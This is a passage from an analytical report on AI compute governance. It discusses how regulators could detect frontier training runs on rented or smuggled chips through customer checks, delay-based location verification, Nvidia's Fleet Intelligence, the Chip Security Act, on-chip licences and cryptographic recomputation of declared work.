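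To get below the speed limit without taking longer, the operator must run at least eleven to fifteen jobs at once. These jobs must keep exchanging corrections to the weights, and that traffic is hard to hide. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes. If a job sent that much once a second, about the usual rate of training steps, it would send 17 million terabytes in 100 days. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, which would still leave some 35,000 terabytes, sent at regular intervals.

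Those experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used only four servers with eight H100s each and models of at most a billion weights, so Seferis and Fist doubt that the technique would work at the frontier. Rahman's simulations are less reassuring, since they estimate that spreading a run over small clusters roughly triples its cost, which a determined state could afford. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the pieces of a run can train almost independently. An operator might train specialised parts of a model separately and combine them at the end.

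Seferis and Fist argue that an operator disguising training can only add fake activity to the real work, not reduce the computing, speed or bandwidth that the work needs. This is true of the total computing for a given training method. But an operator can reduce the speed needed by waiting longer, and the bandwidth needed by changing the method, as the low-communication experiments did. The claim therefore holds only if the thresholds are so low that useful training below them takes too long. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will accept at most about 18 months, and they consider a delay of three years or more "effectively safe" because frontier models will have advanced by then.

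The thresholds also become less effective as algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If 750 H100s need just over four years to train a model today, they would need about 17 months to train an equally capable one after a year of such progress, and less than six months after two. A regulator that wants to prevent that capability has to keep lowering the threshold, which subjects more ordinary customers to it. The thresholds also don't help against an operator that downloads a finished open model and cheaply removes its safety training.

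### Recognising training and connecting accounts

Seferis and Fist argue for their method but did not test it on recorded jobs, so it has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate could be high, because many more companies can rent 1,000 chips than can finance frontier training. A company that runs a popular chatbot on 2,000 rented H100s exceeds the speed limit even if it never trains anything, so the method will flag it for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection, and because few companies can finance frontier training.

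The method therefore mainly detects a job's size, and someone still has to determine whether a large job is training. Telemetry can help, but detectors may miss unfamiliar disguises, as the laboratory tests showed, so an inspector may need to examine the customer's code or ask the customer to explain its work.

Splitting a run among several names can also hide it, because the method adds up each customer's jobs separately. If fifteen jobs run under fifteen names, a provider has fifteen apparently unrelated customers, each below the speed limit. If the jobs run at different providers, each provider can measure only its own end of the traffic. The measurements are hard to fake, but adding them up correctly depends on customers' identities, which are easier to fake.

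Additional names do expose the operator to additional checks. Suppose a provider sees through a false identity 10 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen false identities fails is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁵,

or about 79 percent. But the same forger may supply all fifteen sets of documents, and if one set is good enough to pass, the others probably are too. The chance of discovery then stays closer to 10 percent. Providers can make the checks more independent by using different kinds of evidence, such as the source of the money, a visit to the company's office and the traffic between accounts.

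Providers would also have to share what they know with one another or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist say this is only partly in place and consider the main obstacle political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers use customer identifiers instead of legal names. This works only if every provider gives the same customer the same identifier, so somebody has to check whether accounts under different names have the same owner.

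Every provider that can host part of a frontier training run has to share its records, because an operator can split the run among several providers. If the run is split into fifteen pieces, any company with about 800 H100s, or roughly one megawatt of computing equipment, could host one. Splitting it into smaller pieces would increase the number of providers that have to take part. The argument that sharing should be manageable counts only the providers that can run a whole frontier training job, of which there are fewer than ten. An operator will look for a provider that keeps its records to itself, since even one can hide a piece of the run.

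### What cash reporting adds

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the government. People who know this threshold and have something to hide have long tried to avoid a report by making several smaller deposits. Seferis and Fist take the term "structuring" from this practice.

The threshold remains useful because other rules support it. A bank has to add together the cash that one person deposits in a day. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the money is lawful, so a prosecutor can rely on the pattern of deposits and the customer's intent without proving where the cash came from. Banks also have to report suspicious activity below the threshold, and they may not tell the customer that they have done so. The list of customers reported this way is therefore secret, although the threshold is public. In Kerckhoffs's terms, that list is the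 key, and unlike a chip's signing key, the operator never has to hold it.

Regulators of computing could copy all of this. The November 2026 rule already adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which share resources and workloads as one system, but a job split across unconnected data centres can still stay below the threshold at each one. An explicit ban on splitting jobs to avoid a threshold would cover that case too. It would also raise L in the hiding condition, because the operator could be penalised for the splitting as well as the training. Keeping reports confidential would prevent an operator from learning which behaviour attracts attention by opening one account after another.

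Splitting cash is much easier than splitting a training run. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten clusters must communicate to train a model together, which usually makes the training slower or more expensive. A large run also takes weeks or months, so providers have time to compare records before it ends. These differences give compute monitors an advantage over those who monitor cash deposits, at least while distributed training remains inefficient.

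Banks, however, can decide whether to file the basic report from the amount of a deposit alone, whereas a cloud provider cannot tell from the number of chips whether a customer is training a model. A shop that deposits $9,000 every evening may simply take in that much each day, and a bank can check by comparing the deposits with the shop's trade. A cloud provider has fewer ways to judge whether a new AI company really needs 700 chips.

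Customer checks also cover only rented compute. A developer that trains on its own chips is its own provider and would have to report itself. To monitor such a developer, a regulator needs inspections or evidence from the chips, because there is no independent provider whose records it could request.

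## Location checks and other mechanisms built into chips

A chip's location is the easiest fact for a monitor to establish from the chip itself. Checking it would also help against smuggling, because the check doesn't depend on papers that a reseller can forge.

### How a reply limits distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several ways of locating AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) and considered delay-based checks the most promising. A check works as follows:

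1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that its maker stored in it, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark verifies the signature with the matching public key, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

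No signal travels faster than light, and light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most

d = 200,000 × t / 2

kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A radio link can be faster than fibre, so the strict limit uses the speed of light in a vacuum and is 1,500 kilometres.

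If the landmark and the data centre are both in Kuala Lumpur, a 10-millisecond reply rules out China by either calculation, because the nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,900 kilometres away. Hanoi, however, is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about a millisecond to rule out China. Data takes indirect routes through real networks and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so a chip that really is in Hanoi may be too slow to pass.

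Publishing all of this doesn't weaken the check. An operator can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look as if it might be farther away. The operator can't make a reply from China arrive in Kuala Lumpur sooner than light would, and passing the message through other machines adds time. It also can't prepare signatures in advance, because it doesn't know the next challenge. The only secrets are the challenge, which matters for a few milliseconds, and the chip's private key, which matters for as long as the chip is in use.

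Most of the cost comes from the need to place landmarks near the data centres. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based system with a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each. The highest figure is about the price of 45 of the servers that Lui allegedly smuggled.

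### What the signing key has to withstand

The timing shows how far away the key is, so it shows where the chip is only if the key has never left the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an operator who extracted the key could move the chip and leave a decoy behind to answer the challenges. The landmark would then measure the distance to the decoy, not the chip.

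On Nvidia's chips, the key belongs to a set of functions called confidential computing, which protect a customer's data from others with access to the same machine. Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from commercial confidential-computing hardware. Vendors generally reply that their products are not meant to resist such attacks. Tee and Happel cite a 2025 Nvidia white paper to this effect, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, also generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

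That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly worries about other tenants and the provider's software, but it doesn't suit monitoring well, because the suspect has the chip.

Still, each chip has its own key, so an operator has to repeat the extraction for every chip it wants to move. At the server price in Lui's case, one chip costs about $35,000, and Epoch AI's estimate of smugglers' prices implies a mark-up of $17,500 to $35,000 a chip. Extraction at $5,000 a chip would only reduce the smuggler's profit, but at $40,000 it would eliminate it. The price of extracting keys from thousands of AI chips is the number that matters most for C in the hiding condition, and nobody has published a reliable figure. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software-based checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would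 be, but argues that they would still deter large projects because those would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips.

### Chips that do not answer

When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, the lack of response alone doesn't show why. The chip may be broken, switched off, behind a firewall, in a warehouse or on its way to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay-based checks reveal little about chips being shipped or stored before installation. Most of the alleged diversion in the smuggling cases took place during that period.

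The monitor therefore needs a rule for chips that stop responding. Suppose it tracks 100,000 chips and 1 percent of them are offline at any time for ordinary reasons. That is 1,000 chips, more than the roughly 750 H100s at which the Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing applies. Inspectors could not investigate every missed check, but they could allow 30 days without a response and then ask to see the chip, or a random sample if there were too many. This rule can be public because an operator who knows it gains only those 30 days.

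An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* suggests having systems regularly confirm that their usual neighbours are still there. An operator would then have to move the whole group to move one system without raising an alarm. This could catch the theft of a few servers from a working cluster, but it would not catch an entire shipment diverted before installation.

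### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has sold chips with the necessary keys for several years, but only recently released a tool that uses them to report location. When Nvidia first described the location feature in December 2025, it was an optional software update. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026.

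Nvidia's monitoring software is mainly for maintenance. A data-centre owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings such as power, temperature and errors to Nvidia. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. The agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings.

The agent also collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs. Nvidia's servers compare these with the expected values and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners can enrol Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but the tool does not attest them. Many of the chips in the smuggling cases were H100s. Others have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

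On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. The companies could then show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Losing that status would hurt an established provider more than a shell company. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

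Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Nvidia runs in its own cloud service, and about a sixth of the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes smugglers had sent to China by the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the figure doesn't measure effectiveness. Until the new requirement, installing the tool was voluntary, so smugglers would not have installed it.

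How far the location report can be trusted depends on how Nvidia will verify location during audits, which it has not made public. The limit on distance holds only if the chip signs the challenge while the landmark is timing the reply. If the agent on the server answers the timed message and the GPU signs something separately once a day, the timing locates the agent but gives little evidence of where the chip is. An operator with full control of the server can alter the agent, as with the forged telemetry in the single-chip experiments.

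Owners can also download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the report and that nobody has edited it since, but if the service received a false reading, the signed report would include it.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that the tool still treats offline machines as a maintenance problem. Owners can have machines removed automatically after they have been offline for a set time. The setting is off by default, and removed machines stay in an audit trail and in inventory reports. Automatic removal keeps a technician's screen tidy, but an export inspector would want the machines that have been offline longest at the top of the list.

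### The Chip Security Act

The new requirement is Nvidia's own policy, which Nvidia could withdraw. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include the bill in the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed that act, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

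The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms that include on-site audits, legal declarations by companies and location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill doesn't require delay-based checks. The Budget Office expects the department to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

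These options differ greatly in how well they work once they are public. A declaration is reliable only if the company is honest. An audit's strength depends on how much warning the company gets, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version provides only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Advance warning could give a company time to set up replica servers like those in the Supermicro case. Rehman also criticises the deadline, which allows the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

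Requiring chips to answer a landmark is the hardest option to evade, according to MIT Technology Review. Infobae, citing the same magazine, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest. This is plausible, because an inspector has to travel to every site for each audit, while a landmark can check thousands of chips a day. But landmarks can't fully replace audits, which can find chips that have never been online.

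In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips, though they never put this in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. "Untested" is still fair if it means that nobody has tried the checks on owners who want to defeat them.

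Other objections would apply even to a system that worked perfectly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a government mandate would make foreign buyers doubt the security and privacy of American technology, even though companies have good commercial reasons to track chips voluntarily. If enough of those buyers switched to Chinese chips, the United States would lose even its current ability to count their computing power at the point of sale.

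China's government has raised a similar concern about chips sold to China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. In response to similar objections in the United States, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill's text explicitly forbids backdoors.

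A delay-based check needs neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data, but a Chinese buyer can't confirm from the outside that the firmware does nothing else. Publishing the source code of Fleet Intelligence's agent only partly solves this problem, because the agent runs on the server and the chip has its own firmware. Buyers therefore have a reason to want public designs whether publication helps or harms the monitor.

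### Meters and licences

Location checks don't show what a chip is computing or let anyone stop it. Proposed hardware for these purposes varies widely in maturity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates each on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Some, such as customer checks and site inspections, don't require changing the chip. The table lists the ones that do and the secret each depends on.

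| Mechanism | State of development, according to Ansari | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check in software | Near-term | The chip's private key |
| Attestation with today's chips | Near-term | The chip's private key |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Needs research and development | The chip's private key |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development | The key that signs the count |
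| Usage licences and off-switches | Needs research and development | The licence issuer's private key |
| Physical chip fingerprints | Need further research | The monitor's unused challenges |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Needs research and development | The keys inside the enclosure |

A meter would count the operations a chip performs. This would fill the largest gap in facility power monitoring, which is that the same energy use can correspond to very different amounts of computing. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters for operations and data traffic that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this option the weakest against an operator that cheats, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. The most secure proposal puts a separate processor between the AI chip and everything else, inside a protective enclosure, to inspect all instructions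 and data that pass. Nobody knows yet how much this would slow the chip.

Usage licences build on metering. Each licence gives a chip a set amount of computing, after which the chip needs a new licence to continue. In one version, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 percent of its performance, so a cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the work of 1,000.

Licences that need renewing would solve the problem of chips that stop responding to location checks. A smuggler can disconnect a chip so that the monitor doesn't know what happened to it. If the chip needs a licence, though, it gets no renewal while disconnected and soon becomes nearly useless, so the monitor no longer has to find it.

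The length of the licence limits how long a violation can continue. The frontier run that would take 100,000 H100s twelve days at full speed would take about a month at 40 percent efficiency, so an operator with a monthly licence could finish it before the issuer could refuse a renewal. A weekly licence would stop the run about a quarter of the way through, but if the issuer's system failed for more than a few days, compliant data centres would shut down too.

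James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small licence checks across the chip, because an off-switch in firmware has single points of failure that a skilled attacker could target. Each check would control logic that the chip needs to work. One check needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 checks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against power measurements and induced faults. But even if that protection made each check four times as large, the checks would use only 2 percent of the transistors. Designing checks that an owner cannot bypass is harder than fitting them on the chip.

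Timing is a greater obstacle than chip area. Ansari cites an estimate that the mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Work that began at the end of 2026 would take effect between 2032 and 2034, and chips already sold would still have no meters or licences. A few companies could now build the mechanisms into nearly every chip, but by then other countries may make their own advanced chips, in which case those companies would no longer control the supply.

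Licences also let whoever controls them disable chips remotely, though Nvidia has told China that its chips have no kill switch. Ansari considers remote disablement speculative for political reasons, even if engineers can build it. The idea has more support within the United States, where Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it goes online.

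### Fingerprints and evidence of tampering

If an operator can extract a chip's key, a monitor could try to recognise the chip by something nobody can copy. Tee and Happel make the many processing units of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and record the order in which they succeed. Tiny manufacturing differences between chips make this order characteristic of each one. The monitor sends a number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race, so the operator can't reuse an old answer for a new seed.

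They tested 24 H200s on a cloud service, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds. Their method matched a single new run to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When it used the better match from two runs, it was right every time, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5 percent. Nobody tried to forge a fingerprint, so the tests don't show how well the method would detect a decoy. It is also unknown whether a fingerprint changes with a chip's age or temperature.

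One run of the race takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long compared with the time a signal needs to travel. An operator that found a way to run it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide another 2,900 kilometres of fibre. A chip can produce a signature from a key far more quickly, which leaves much less room to hide distance this way.

The monitor also has to record the answers before the chip is sold, and it can use each seed only once. Daily checks over five years require about 1,825 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, registering one chip would take almost twelve hours. Weekly checks would take less than two hours to register. The list of unused seeds then becomes the secret key, and the monitor holds it rather than the operator doing so. This is better, provided the operator can't calculate answers without the chip.

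Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some secret, so that an operator that has defeated all the known ones could still be caught by one it doesn't know. This departs from Kerckhoffs's principle because it relies on secret methods. Each secret function would become less valuable after the monitor first used it.

Tamper-evident chips are designed to leave traces that inspectors can find later if a determined owner gets into them. Some designs also destroy the keys or permanently disable the chip when a sensor detects an intrusion. Ansari expects companies to look mostly for flaws in software, while well-funded groups could attack some chips physically. States could take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari therefore regards evidence of tampering as the right standard for treaties,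 as in nuclear safeguards. Ansari worries more that a state might plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, where it would affect every chip.

Random inspection makes tamper evidence stronger. If an operator has opened 1 percent of the 100,000 chips at a site, inspectors who examine 300 chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one, by the same formula as for site visits. This assumes that examiners always recognise the damage and that the opened chips are still at the site. Tamper evidence therefore suits declared sites under a treaty much better than chips that have already disappeared through a reseller.

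### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

None of these proposals has faced large numbers of owners who want to get rid of it, but one earlier feature has. In 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them, so Nvidia limited how fast some cards could mine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia announces that the RTX 3060, a card for gamers, will mine Ethereum at about half speed. |
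| March 2021 | Nvidia confirms that one of its own test drivers removes the limit on some cards. |
| May 2021 | Nvidia announces limited versions of several other cards. |
| August 2021 | Mining software restores about 70 percent of full speed. |
| February 2022 | Hackers break into Nvidia and demand that it remove the limiter. |
| May 2022 | Mining software restores full speed on most of the limited cards. |
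| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining. |

A full countermeasure took about 15 months to appear, though Nvidia's own mistake opened the first gap within weeks. Nvidia had not published how the limiter recognised mining, but owners did not need this information because they could try a workaround on their own cards and see at once from the mining speed whether it had worked. This fits Swire's argument about repeated attacks. Once someone had written software that worked, other miners could download it and evade the limit with almost no effort.

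The limiter may still have been worthwhile. It slowed miners for more than a year while demand was high, and full speed returned only four months before Ethereum mining ended. People monitoring compute could also benefit from a mechanism that lasts 15 months, but only if they knew the protection was temporary and had a replacement ready to install on existing chips.

The comparison with AI chips is imperfect. Miners were numerous and shared their tools, whereas a few large companies own most AI chips and depend on Nvidia for repairs, updates and new deliveries. But a state could spend far more than any miner to remove a restriction from AI chips.

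### Public designs with protected keys

The limiter had to detect forbidden work from the card's behaviour, so it had the same weakness as the detectors in the single-chip tests. A licence check only has to check for a valid signature, so its designers can publish every circuit. Ansari notes that proposals for the most secure versions recommend open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for this reason. Outsiders can then look for flaws before the chips are made, when designers can still correct them cheaply. Publishing the design would also partly answer China's question about hidden functions, as long as buyers could confirm that the finished chip matches it.

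Attestation and location checks require the chip to sign, so the private key has to be in the operator's building. For licences, the issuer signs, and the chip needs only the public key to check the signature. An operator that reads everything in such a chip learns nothing that would let it write its own licence. To get around the check, it would have to alter each chip's circuit. In this respect, licences follow Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than location checks do, although they are much further from being ready.

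A public design still needs protection against the maker's own errors. Nvidia itself released the driver that removed the mining limit, so a check that accepted only Nvidia's software would not have stopped it. After an update replaces a faulty version, the chip must also block that version from being reinstalled. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 appears to have such protection for its firmware, but they think its current form is probably not secure enough and that new chips may be necessary.

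The issuer's key can also leak. The hackers of February 2022 published certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. A stolen licensing key would be far worse than a key taken from one chip, since it would unlock every chip that accepted it. Some proposals would therefore require several governments to approve each licence. A thief would then have to steal several keys, but if every government had to agree, any one of them could switch off the others' data centres by refusing to sign.

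## Cryptographic records and recomputation of declared work

To find out which model a chip trained and on what data, which location checks and licences do not show, a monitor can require the operator to keep records of its computing. The monitor then repeats parts of the work to test whether the records are true. Researchers designed these methods to be public from the start. The operator can know every step, as long as it cannot predict which records the monitor will test.

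### From weight fingerprints to training records

In an early proposal, Shavit (2023) suggested that chips log fingerprints of model weights. One chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but that fragment contains millions or billions of numbers, which a different training run would almost certainly not reproduce. The fingerprint therefore links the chip to one particular run.

The operator has to account for each fingerprint with a training transcript, which contains the training settings, the data in the order the model received them, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights saved during training). From a genuine transcript, the monitor can work out how much computing the run used, what the data contained and how well the finished model performs.

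Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose the rules forbid runs above 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and an operator with 100,000 H100s trains a model using twice that many. The operations above the limit would keep about 4,000 chips busy for a year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors who examine 60 randomly chosen chips a year have a 90 percent chance of catching the run. If the operator had 10 million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 6,000 for the same chance. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

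The scheme depends on firmware and signing keys in the operator's building, so it shares the weaknesses of location checks. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, Shavit expects some chips will have to be exempt, and the guarantee will cover only the chips the operator lets the monitor watch.

### Commit, sample and recompute

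Newer designs collect their evidence differently but test it in much the same way:

1. The operator divides its work into small pieces, such as single answers from a chatbot or short stretches of a training run. For each piece, it records everything needed to repeat the work.
2. It sends the monitor a hash of each record. This is a commitment, because the operator cannot change the record later without changing the hash. The hash alone tells the monitor nothing useful about the record.
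3. The monitor draws some of the records at random.
4. The operator hands over those records to trusted machines, which check that they match the hashes.
5. The machines repeat the recorded work and compare the results.

The draw has to come after the commitment, because an operator that knew the draw earlier could make the drawn records true and falsify the rest.

Cankaya calculates how many records a monitor has to draw in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. As in the search for opened chips, 300 draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record if 1 percent are false. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and the monitor needs 3,000 draws to get back to 95 percent. These chances are almost the same for a billion records as for a million.

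A whole frontier training run is easier to expose than false records that make up only 1 percent of the total. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations uses nearly 12 percent of their capacity. If the operator has to account for that share with false records, and each record represents the same amount of computing, checking 25 records at random has a 95 percent chance of exposing the run.

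These figures assume that a check catches every false record and never fails a true one. If hardware faults made one true record in a thousand fail, about a quarter of 300-draw audits of a compliant operator would raise a false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to identify typical false alarms before a system goes into use. The two sides would also agree in advance how to determine whether a failed check came from a fault or a violation.

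Training records take up a lot of space, because repeating a stretch of training requires the full weights saved at the start of that stretch. A 100-day run at one step a second has about 8.6 million steps. Suppose the operator saves a model with a trillion weights, at 2 terabytes a copy, every 1,000 steps. It must store about 17,000 terabytes, and repeating 300 stretches takes 3.5 percent of the original computing. Saving every 100 steps reduces the computing needed to repeat 300 stretches to 0.35 percent, but requires ten times the storage.

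In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) reduce the storage by repeating the commitment and the draw during the run. After each pass through the training data, the trainer commits to its checkpoints, learns which stretches the verifier has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints for the others. This reduced storage 5- to 17-fold in their tests. But they warn that the check is weaker if the number of draws is fixed and they are revealed gradually. A trainer that had counted all the draws would know that the rest of the run would not be checked, like the operator in von Stengel's model after the only inspection.

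### Proofs of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this kind of test for training. A developer saves checkpoints and the order of the data, and a verifier reruns some of the stretches between checkpoints. Rounding differences build up, so two runs of the same stretch can give different results, and the verifier accepts any result that is close enough. The aim was to make producing a false record take at least as much work as honest training.

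Later researchers constructed records that passed the test with less computing than real training, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The original scheme also used a rule of thumb to choose which stretches of the run to rerun, so an operator that knows the rule can partly predict which ones the verifier will check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed several further tests that together addressed all the attacks published until then, though they may still fail against new ones. Some of these tests need so little computing that a verifier can apply them to every stretch of the run, whereas it has enough computing to rerun only a few.

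Compute monitoring makes the problem harder because an operator hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript to work from, and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the training cost. Shavit left a secure and efficient test to later work, but suggested two rules that would help. The operator would have to start each run from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so that it could not present one long run as several short ones. It would also have to commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will fingerprint. The second rule is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data does not exist until training begins.

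Shavit also suggested that monitors build up a secret collection of tests. The operator would have to commit to its transcript without knowing the tests, which might deter it from falsifying anything. Like Tee and Happel's secret chip fingerprints, such tests lose value with use.

SciCheck is one of the few working prototypes with measured error rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 2,700 training runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. It rejected 0 to 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the network. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 out of a possible 1.

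The prototype has two parts. One compares statistics from the submitted run with those from a run that the verifier trains itself, and the other reruns randomly chosen stretches of the submitted run. Invented runs that copied genuine statistics passed every statistical test the researchers tried, and only rerunning exposed them. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the network once, mostly because of the verifier's own run. No monitor could pay for that much computing for frontier training runs. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and accounted for most of the accuracy.

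### Repeating inference exactly

The allowance for rounding differences gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat, but monitors may not need it for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which presents Cankaya's evidence, reports that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern inference software exactly if it knows the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. The checking machines can then reproduce the rounding even on different hardware, though the emulator that does this is a slow proof of concept.

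A less demanding approach accepts small differences and tests whether they are statistically normal. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this detects even subtle changes to a model's configuration. The paper did not test the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference that would need a modified check. Statistical tests can limit how much information an operator can disguise as rounding noise, but they cannot reduce it to zero.

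### Network taps and checking machines

Cankaya's paper, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes a complete system for two rival states. The system has not been built, but Cankaya thinks most of it could be assembled from existing components. It is meant to be added to existing data centres for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

The monitor groups a few hundred AI chips into a unit and taps the fibre-optic cable that connects the unit to the outside. The tap copies all traffic, including users' requests and the model's answers, but sends the monitor only hashes of it. The operator keeps the traffic. A splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator the same stream of hashes that the monitor receives, so the operator can recalculate them and confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.

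When the monitor samples some of the hashes, the operator sends the matching traffic to an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three checking machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the monitor and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Each machine checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it was permitted. A verdict leaves the room only if the machines agree.

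Repeating the work of a large model takes powerful chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya therefore splits each checking machine into two parts. A fast, untrusted chip repeats the computation without receiving the result that the operator claimed, so it cannot fake a match. A very simple trusted processor then compares the two results.

A single chip that both states trusted would make all this unnecessary, but Cankaya advises against trying to build one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. New AI chips also take years to develop. Cankaya's design instead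 requires both sides to trust only simple parts, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which inspectors can examine under a microscope or take apart.

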